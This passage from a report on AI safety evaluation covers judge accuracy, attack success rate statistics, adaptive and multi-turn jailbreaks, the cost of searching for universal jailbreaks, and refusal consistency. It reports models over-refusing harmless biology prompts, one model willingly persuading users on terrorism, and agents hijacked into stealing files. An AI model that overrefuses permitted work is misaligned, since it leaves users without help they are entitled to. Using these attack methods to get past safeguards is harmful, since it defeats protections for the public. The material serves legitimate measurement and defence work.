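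Scale AI's public *Fortress* leaderboard lists the same three judges but now includes newer models, such as Meta's Muse Spark. The published check of those judges used responses that red-teamers collected in spring 2025, so it provides little evidence of how well the judges score responses from the newer models.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

FORTRESS leaves out cyberattacks, partly because it was hard to set an objective threshold of risk for an automatic judge. The same scanning tool can help a company find its weak points or help a criminal break in. Oathout and colleagues, also at Scale AI, deal with this by giving each conversation two scores.

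Graders score the request before reading the response, because a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make the same request look malicious. They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply. A user who has received an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who has received working code only has to find a target.

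The two scores together determine whether the response is a failure and how severe it is. The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give to fail. If the user asks a defensive question, the model fails only if it returns working attack code, but if the user names a victim, describing a method is enough to fail. The FORTRESS questions are tied to one fixed request, so they don't need a threshold that varies with the request.

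Graders also judge everything the user has received by the end of the conversation, so a tool delivered in harmless-looking pieces counts the same as one delivered at once. A benchmark of single messages cannot test for this. However, each conversation now needs two judgements, and graders can disagree on either. A team with a fixed set of requests could make grading easier by scoring every request once, before testing starts, and then writing yes-or-no questions for the responses.

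### How closely model judges agree with people

Several studies have compared a model judge's labels with human labels and reported around 90% agreement. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested the judge that his company, Aymara, offers to developers. One person labelled 226 responses without seeing the judge's labels. *SARSteer* (2025) used 500 responses in a study of models that take audio as well as text, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270.

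Overall agreement combines two kinds of error: harmful responses that the judge misses and harmless ones that it flags. The last two columns of the table below show these errors separately, calculated from each study's figures.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 226 responses | 93% | 9% | about 6% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | 91% | 2% | 14% |
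| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 responses | 87% | about 13% | about 13% |
| Knight and colleagues | Answers to rubric questions | 89% | 6% | about 27% |

The agreement figures are similar, but the share of harmless items flagged varies more than fourfold. Calculating the 27% for FORTRESS requires assuming that its agreement, precision and recall figures all describe the same answers. The 27% probably overstates how often the panel would wrongly flag a plain refusal, because about three quarters of the answers in that check were a true "yes", which suggests that most of the responses contained real help.

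Published error rates need careful reading too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, calculated by dividing 10 and 26 errors by all 270 responses. Statisticians divide false positives by the number of harmless responses and false negatives by the number of harmful ones, which makes both rates about 13%.

Some studies from 2026 report good results for model judges. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) measured agreement on whether responses were safe using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, although the sample had only 80 items.

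*A Coin Flip for Safety* found much worse results. It compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from models under attack. On an even mix of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people had labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which make up most of an ordinary test and raise agreement, so the result is compatible with 90% agreement across a whole exercise. It suggests that judges do worst on borderline responses, which largely determine the failure rate. The four judges were older models, and stronger ones may do better.

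False alarms can also distort comparisons between attacks. One attack in the same study made up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and every attempt was another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison it appeared the most successful, but it came last after a correction for false alarms.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can correct a failure rate if they know two things about the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The observed failure rate is the sum of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

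observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

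Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and flags 5% of model A's responses and 2.5% of model B's as failures. The corrected failure rates are about 3.4% and 0.6%, so A fails about six times as often as B, although its reported rate is only twice as high. In 1,000 responses from each model, the judge would flag 50 from A and 25 from B. About 20 of the flags on each model would be false alarms, leaving roughly 30 correctly flagged failures for A and 5 for B. The correction hardly changes the difference in percentage points, but it changes the ratio a great deal because most of B's flags are false alarms.

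This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. That may well be false if the models write differently, as when OpenAI's grader marked Claude's nuanced refusals as failures. Suppose A discusses the topic at length when it refuses, and the judge wrongly flags 4.5% of its harmless responses, while B refuses curtly and the judge wrongly flags 1%. The same observed rates then give true rates of about 0.6% for A and 1.7% for B. B's true rate is almost three times A's, so the correction with shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order.

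Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this, using exam questions instead of harmful requests. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. The judge's raw scores placed the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates placed it 33.0 points behind. When Fiedler measured the judge's errors separately for each model, the same formula gave a range too wide to be useful. A different method that relied more on the human labels correctly placed the more accurate model ahead, but by 14.9 points. The judge was too inaccurate on one of the models for any correction to work well.

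Safety judges can also be less accurate on some models than on others. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. On two of the models, two newer judges reported success rates that differed by about 30%. Testers comparing vendors should therefore have people label a sample of each model's responses and calculate the judge's error rates for each model separately.

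Small samples limit this approach when failures are rare. If a judge flags 4 out of 200 harmless responses, the estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%. At 5%, every failure in the example could be a false alarm. It is safer for people to read every response the judge flags, which is only 75 across both models in the example. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

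## What does an attack success rate tell you?

Once a judge has labelled the responses, testers divide the number of safeguard failures by a total to get an attack success rate. They can choose from several totals, and the rate depends heavily on which one they use. In November 2026, the red-teaming firm Gray Swan held a public challenge in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a success rate of 2.8%, because 157,308 of about 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards. It would be equally accurate to report a rate of 26%, because 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once.

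### Per attempt, per request and per attacker

The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on what counts as one attempt. Gray Swan counts each user message, so a conversation that succeeds only on its twentieth message has a rate of 5%. A team that counts whole conversations would record 100% for the same conversation.

The rate per request within k attempts is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it means little unless the testers state k. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name for this, because it measures the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

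The rate per attacker is the share of people who succeed at least once within their budget. It depends on whom the testers recruit and how long those people keep trying. Participants in the November challenge sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. With the same 2.8% chance of success for every message, almost anyone who sent that many would have broken a model, but about three quarters of the participants never did. The rest averaged 133 breaks each. Differences in skill probably explain part of this gap, but many participants may also have sent only a few messages.

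The success rate also depends on whether you count chats or models. In the earlier prompt-injection contest on Gray Swan's platform, attacks succeeded in about 3% of chats. But participants broke all 13 models at least once, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute. When hundreds of people attack every model, knowing that someone broke a particular one doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

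The rate also depends on whether the attacker starts with attacks that have already worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% on every agent they tested. The 3% figure includes the failed experiments, which an attacker with a list of proven attacks can skip.

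### How the rate grows with repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula assumes that p is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. Sending an identical prompt many times comes close to meeting these assumptions. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the vendor suspends after ten attempts will do worse.

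The formula also applies to one request at a time, and it can be badly wrong if testers put in the average rate for a whole set of requests. Take a model that fails on 1.4% of attempts, which is the figure Gray Swan gives for GPT-6.2 Astra in its tests on chemical weapons. Perhaps every request is equally weak and fails 1.4% of the time. Or perhaps one request in ten fails 14% of the time and the others never fail. The average is the same, but the share of requests that fail at least once soon differs:

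| Attempts at each request | Every request equally weak | One request in ten weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 8% |
| 50 | 51% | 10% |
| 500 | over 99% | 10% |

Neither pattern is safer for every purpose. If the weakness is even, a patient attacker can eventually get help with any request, but needs about 71 attempts on average. If it is uneven, nine in ten requests are always refused, but an attacker who wants help with one of the weak requests needs only about seven attempts. Uneven weakness may also be easier to fix, if the developer knows which requests are weak.

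Success rates can vary widely between attacks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks hidden in the data it was reading. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each try, the second average would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing.

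The five tasks also differed in how much harm they would do, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the average. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the harmless email task.

The spread of weakness across prompts also explains why, in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, a higher temperature raised the chance of at least one success in 49 responses but hardly changed the success rate for single responses. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for single responses, but a prompt that succeeds occasionally is likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

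Repetition can make a jailbreak method look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported an 88% success rate for its best jailbreak method on that model, also with about 50 tries per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a method works within 50 tries should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain prompt 50 times.

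More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses. If those errors are independent, about 64% of requests will be flagged at least once in 50 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large effect of this kind when it repeated unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% under a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% under a model judge, and 42% under an informal manual review. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

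A report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes for each request. Readers can then calculate the average success rate, see whether it varies between requests, and estimate it for different attempt budgets. If people carried out the attacks, the report should also show how the attempts and successes were distributed among them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* similarly recommends publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates at several budgets. Testers who can't publish dangerous requests can identify each one by a number and a broad topic instead.

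### How much of the rate is chance

Even a well-defined rate is an estimate from a sample. Suppose model A fails on 14 of 1,000 independent attempts (1.4%) and model B on 23 (2.3%). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.8% to 2.3% for A and from about 1.5% to 3.4% for B. The method used to calculate such an interval would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The interval for the difference between the two rates includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that A is safer.

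A result of zero failures also has an interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 independent attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Kaur's figure of 299 requests comes from the same calculation, solved for n instead of p.

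Other methods give slightly different limits. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used the Wilson method when checking the automatic judge in their tests for FAR.AI. The judge wrongly flagged none of 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, which gave an upper limit of 3.7% for its false-positive rate. The rule of three would give 3%.

All of these calculations assume independent attempts, but repeated runs of one request are not independent evidence about other requests. For the earlier model, on which one request in ten is weak, a tester who picks 300 requests at random and tries each once has only about a 1.5% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who makes the same number of attempts by trying ten requests 30 times each has about a 35% chance of seeing none, mostly because the ten may not include a weak request. If this tester applied the rule of three to 300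 attempts, the upper limit would be 1%, below the true rate of 1.4%. With no failures on only ten requests, about a quarter of all requests could still be weak.

Testers who want to estimate the average rate should therefore spread their attempts over many requests. They also need to repeat requests to see how the rate grows with more attempts, so a sensible design might use several hundred requests with a few attempts at each and more attempts on a random subset. To calculate the interval, they can treat each request as one unit and measure how much the rates vary between requests. Attempts by the same person may not be independent either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced its results, so its chats provide less evidence than the same number of independent attacks would.

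A judge that makes different errors on different models can also create a false difference between their attack success rates, even when the confidence intervals are narrow. A larger sample would only make the testers more confident in that difference.

### Why a clean static result says little about adaptive attacks

A confidence interval for an attack success rate applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. If a model resists 300 attacks drawn at random from a public collection, it will probably resist most of the rest of the collection. But an adaptive attacker searches for an attack that works on this particular model. Even if the model resists 99.9% of all plausible attacks, an attacker who knows how to find the remaining 0.1% could still get past its safeguards.

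In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much attack success rates can rise when attackers adapt to a defence. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used fixed attacks or weak automated ones. The group used automated attackers that scored each round of attacks and used the scores to improve the next. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two that relied on protective instructions in the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and over 95% with adaptive ones.

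The study is a limited guide to commercial products. The group tested each defence in isolation, whereas vendors usually combine several. It also chose the attack it expected to work best on each defence and assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. The results are strong evidence that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on static tests can offer almost no protection against a capable attacker, but they don't imply that 90% of attacks on a commercial model would succeed.

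CAISI found a similar difference on a commercial model, although with agent hijacking rather than refusals. The strongest existing attack succeeded against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was much more resistant to the old attacks than its predecessor, so a test using only those attacks would have correctly shown an improvement but missed most of the remaining weakness.

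The origin of the attacks in a static set also matters. In the contest that CAISI helped analyse, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A set made up mostly of attacks that worked on weak models may therefore be too easy a test for a robust one. Failing a static test is much more informative than passing it, because an attacker can reuse the attacks that worked.

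### The cost of finding a jailbreak

If a determined attacker can eventually break every model, testers can instead estimate how much the attacker has to spend. The simplest estimate is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate the spending needed to find one universal jailbreak, which they define as a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

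Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has a pool of candidate jailbreaks and tries them in random order. The attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. If a candidate passes, the attacker tests it on about 100 requests, and stops once one proves universal. The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates the attacker has to try. They raise the estimate if the successful candidates are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

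Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, one candidate in 20 passes the screen, and one in 100 is universal. The attacker goes through about 100 candidates, makes about 13 attempts per candidate on average, and spends around $64. Without the screen, the attacker would run the full test on every candidate and spend about $515. The safeguards are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker's method. Timm and colleagues found a difference of similar size for Grok 4.5, where the median estimate was $164 with the screen and $925 without it.

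A search that finds no universal jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, then by the rule of three, up to about one in 333 candidates in the wider pool could still be. If each of the 1,000 failed at the screen, rejecting it cost $0.40, so an attacker would have to spend at least about $133 on average to find a universal jailbreak. The true figure could be far higher, and the pool may contain no universal jailbreak. If the testers had stopped after 100 candidates, the bound would have been only $13. A higher bound may therefore mean only that the testers searched for longer, and two models with the same bound may differ greatly in how well they resist universal jailbreaks.

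The judge's errors make such a bound less secure. Timm and colleagues' automatic judge missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in the sample that people checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fall short of the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge they may have undercounted. However, people who checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no jailbreaks that the judge had missed.

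The estimate also depends on the attacker's tools and skill. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques, and count only what the vendor charges for using the model. Someone starting from nothing would have to spend much more. A more skilled attacker might spend less, since combinations chosen by an expert produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones on the two weaker models. The tests also left out adaptive attacks, which cost more to run but can work better against the strongest models. Because the formula includes the price of an attempt, a vendor could double the measured cost by doubling its prices, without improving its safeguards.

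Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore cost when they judge a defence. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware, however inconvenient the attack. That is the right standard for a developer worried about a foreign intelligence service. But most people who misuse a commercial model have less money and patience, and a cost of several thousand dollars may deter them. For a buyer comparing products, the estimated cost of breaking each one is probably more useful than a record of which ones have been broken, as long as every estimate assumes the same attacker.

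Expert time may be a better measure of effort than money when people do most of the work. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. An average over all topics would hide that difference, so testers should report the time separately for each kind of harm.

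## How consistent are refusals?

Refusal consistency is how reliably a model makes the same decision, whether to refuse or to comply, when the meaning of a request stays the same and something irrelevant changes. If a model always made the same decision about a request, an attacker would gain nothing by asking again. Clearly nothing relevant has changed when a tester sends the same prompt twice, but this is harder to judge when the second request comes after ten messages of conversation or goes to a vendor with different rules.

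Each kind of change needs its own measure:

| What changes | Measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | Flip rate: the share of requests that get more than one decision in a stated number of runs |
| Wording or language | The share of requests whose most common decision differs between wordings or languages |
| Turns of a conversation | The attack success rate in conversations minus the rate for the same number of separate messages |
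| Model version | The number of requests newly refused and the number newly answered |
| Vendor | The share of requests on which two vendors' models make different decisions |

Testers need to know the flip rate, which is how often a model's decision changes between identical runs, before they can interpret the other measures. If a model flips, a single run of each wording will show differences that have nothing to do with wording, so it is better to run each wording several times and compare the most common decisions. Testers should compare versions or vendors request by request rather than by total refusals, because two models that each refuse half of a set might refuse opposite halves.

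### A flip rate from 25 responses

Suppose a tester sends a model five harmful requests, five times each:

| Request | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share with the most common decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 100% |
| 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | comply | 80% |
| 3 | comply | comply | comply | comply | comply | 100% |
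| 4 | refuse | comply | refuse | comply | refuse | 60% |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 100% |

The model refused requests 2 and 4 in some runs and complied in others, so the flip rate is 40% (two of five requests). It refused 17 of the 25 times (68%), but a tester who ran each request only once would have reported 60% or 80%, depending on the run. Request 3 counts as perfectly consistent even though the model gave harmful help every time.

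The flip rate also rises with the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both decisions is about 41% in five runs and 88% in 20, so flip rates can be compared only when the number of runs is the same. One alternative is the chance that two runs of the same request disagree, which doesn't grow with the number of runs. In the table, 10 of the 50 pairs (20%) disagree.

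### Repeated runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025, sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, four open models that anyone can download and run. Each model received each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that set the random choices a model makes while writing). A judge then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

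Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Larsen's stability index is the share of the 20 responses with the most common label, as in the last column of the table above. Between 7% and 12% of requests scored below 0.8, which Larsen counts as unstable. Gemma, the most stable model, also refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and was among the least stable.

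Temperature had a large effect. In five runs at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped. At temperature 1, the average was 19.4%. Some flips occurred because the judge occasionally labeled identical responses differently. This explains at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

The flip rate also depends on the three labels, because a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip. Across all 20 runs, the average flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. So for about one request in nine, the model gave full help in some runs but not in others. The topic mattered even more: about 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about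 self-harm. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to any one topic.

These four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and ran without a system prompt or safety classifier. Larsen leaves open whether larger or closed models behave the same way. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It ran 141 biology research prompts five times each on 19 models at a temperature of 0.7. It also paired runs of Claude Opus 4.5 with runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same prompts, and the two versions made different decisions in only 6 of 703 pairs. If either version had often changed its decision between runs, many more pairs would have disagreed. In Larsen's models at the same temperature, about 5% of responses differed from the most common label for their request.

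The two studies used different prompts and labels, but a filter outside the model could plausibly explain Claude's consistency. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals by the four Claude models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter produced them from a few standard templates. Such a filter may be less affected by the randomness in the model's writing. Larsen's results therefore probably overstate the flip rate for products that rely on such filters, and may be a better guide to products that rely mostly on trained refusals.

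A buyer could check how consistent refusals are by repeating prompts on the product itself. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores after three runs per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when the prompts were repeated more times. However, the study counts gibberish as a failure, so part of the difference may be unrelated to refusals. Broadwater also warns that repeated calls to a deployed service may not be independent, because they share servers and rate limits, so the usual confidence interval may be too narrow.

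### Rewordings and languages

Wording can decide whether a model answers even an ordinary consumer question. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examines how AI recommends local services such as doctors and nursing homes. In one part of the study, the AI never refused when asked for a list, but when asked about advice or trust, it refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

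A single word can determine whether a model refuses a harmless request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Some of that fall could have been chance, because a request chosen for being refused once may get an answer the next time anyway. But replacing a neutral word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points, so the choice of word must explain most of the larger falls.

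When a model refuses more harmful requests, it can also refuse more harmless ones. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms (25% for commands and 30% for statements). These phrasings seem to have made the model more cautious in general, without making it better at recognising harm.

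Professional context can make a model refuse more often, contrary to what a user would expect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found this effect in small open models when a prompt mentioned a lawyer or a supreme court. On the topic with the most refusals, rewording the lawyer introduction hardly changed Llama's refusals (11 and 12 out of 200) but raised those of another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57. A law firm that tests only one introduction may therefore learn little about how a model will respond to staff who introduce themselves differently.

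Refusals are harder to compare across languages, since a model may fail to help because it doesn't understand the request, as apparently happened with the Claude models in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Testers should check that the model can answer harmless questions in each language and that the judge is equally accurate in all of them.

### Turns of a conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with conversations on 15 closed models. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers worry about weaknesses that standard tests miss. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's answers, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 attacks. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

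| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Single-turn attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite had about the same single-turn attack success rate as Grok without reasoning, yet it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. Single-turn results alone would have been a poor basis for ranking these models for use in a chatbot.

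It is less clear how much of the change comes from conversation itself. An attacker with several turns can stop after the first, so a capable attacker should succeed in at least as many conversations as single messages on the same requests. For all three Nova models, the success rate was 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must have differed in another way, such as the attacks they used or how they counted them. Cisco counted individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than the multi-turn rate.

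*MT-JailBench* (2026) also cautions that a multi-turn method may succeed more often because it writes better prompts, chooses better when to change direction, or searches for longer. A fairer comparison would set, say, ten turns in one conversation against ten separate messages, all aimed at the same request. Conley and Chang also tested models without the system prompts and content filters that surround a finished product. Their results are good evidence that single-turn rankings can mislead, but weaker evidence that a GPT-5.4 product would fail nine times as often in conversation.

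An earlier message can also change whether a model refuses a later request, even when nobody is adapting an attack. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a sales technique in which someone makes a large request before a smaller one. When the larger request came first, Claude Opus 5 complied 36.5 points more often with small requests for a verdict, but 13.3 points less often with requests from public benchmarks that it had previously refused. Because these effects are in opposite directions, an average over both kinds of request could hide most of the inconsistency.

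### Model versions

A newer model may not have better safeguards than its predecessor, though customers often assume it does. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI, February 2026) measured how often models tried to persuade a user of various positions when instructed to. On clearly harmful topics, such as terrorism, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35% of the time. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both stayed below 10%, improving on their predecessors.

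The Gemini result depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade the user about 90% of the time with little reasoning, but only about 25% of the time with a lot. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 35%, so whether the new version looks worse depends on how a customer runs it. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, the new version's rate was 75%, still far above the older model's. They also found that the rate rose and fell across a year of Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend. Google's own testing had found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models, which supports the general finding.

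The test measures whether a model is willing to try to persuade someone, even if the attempt might fail. It also covers a kind of request that many safety tests leave out. According to Kowal and colleagues, leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but many have agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

A new version can also refuse too much. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically in RefusalBench, disagreeing six times, three in each direction. But when Weidener and colleagues paired runs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the newer version refused in 112 pairs where the older one had not, and the reverse happened only once. Random flips would have produced roughly equal numbers, so it helps to report the two directions separately. By majority decision, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them harmless, and answered none that 4.6 had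 refused.

Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study, keeps a public results table, *RefusalBench*, that includes a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless prompts, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for Opus 4.6. The company had to replace two of its three judges before testing Opus 4.8, so its result is not quite comparable with that of Opus 4.7.

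### Vendors

RefusalBench compares refusals across vendors using 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task with a different target. The harmless version uses a human protein with no known biosecurity concern, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm.

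The strict refusal rate counts responses that decline or deflect the task, but not those that partly help. On identical prompts, it ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The last column below shows Youden's J, calculated here as the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0, and one that refuses all the dual-use prompts and none of the harmless ones scores 1.

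| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
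| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it refused almost everything, including more than nine in ten harmless requests, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh on refusal rate but was the best at distinguishing harmless prompts from dual-use ones. Kimi and Llama both behave very consistently across the three kinds of prompt, so a biologist can learn little about a request's risk from either model's refusal.

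A raw refusal rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Grok refused 46% of this set, in which a third of the prompts are harmless. If nine in ten had been harmless and the rest split evenly between borderline and dual-use, it would have refused about 9%, but its J would have been the same.

However, J depends on which prompts a model is expected to refuse. The main version treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, yet one of those prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be useful for making a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts that have no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, which raised its J from 0.13 to 0.92, while the J of GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.38 to 0.06. The public results table uses this second version, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is third there but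 eighth in the paper. Grok came first on both versions. For most buyers, the second version is probably the better test of safety because there is little dispute about what the model should do, but it uses only 15 prompts.

Strict refusal rates also leave out responses that give partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full help on 16% of the dual-use prompts and partial help on 64%. Partial help could be either a nearly complete method with a warning attached or a safe discussion of something related, and Weidener and colleagues leave that question to future work.

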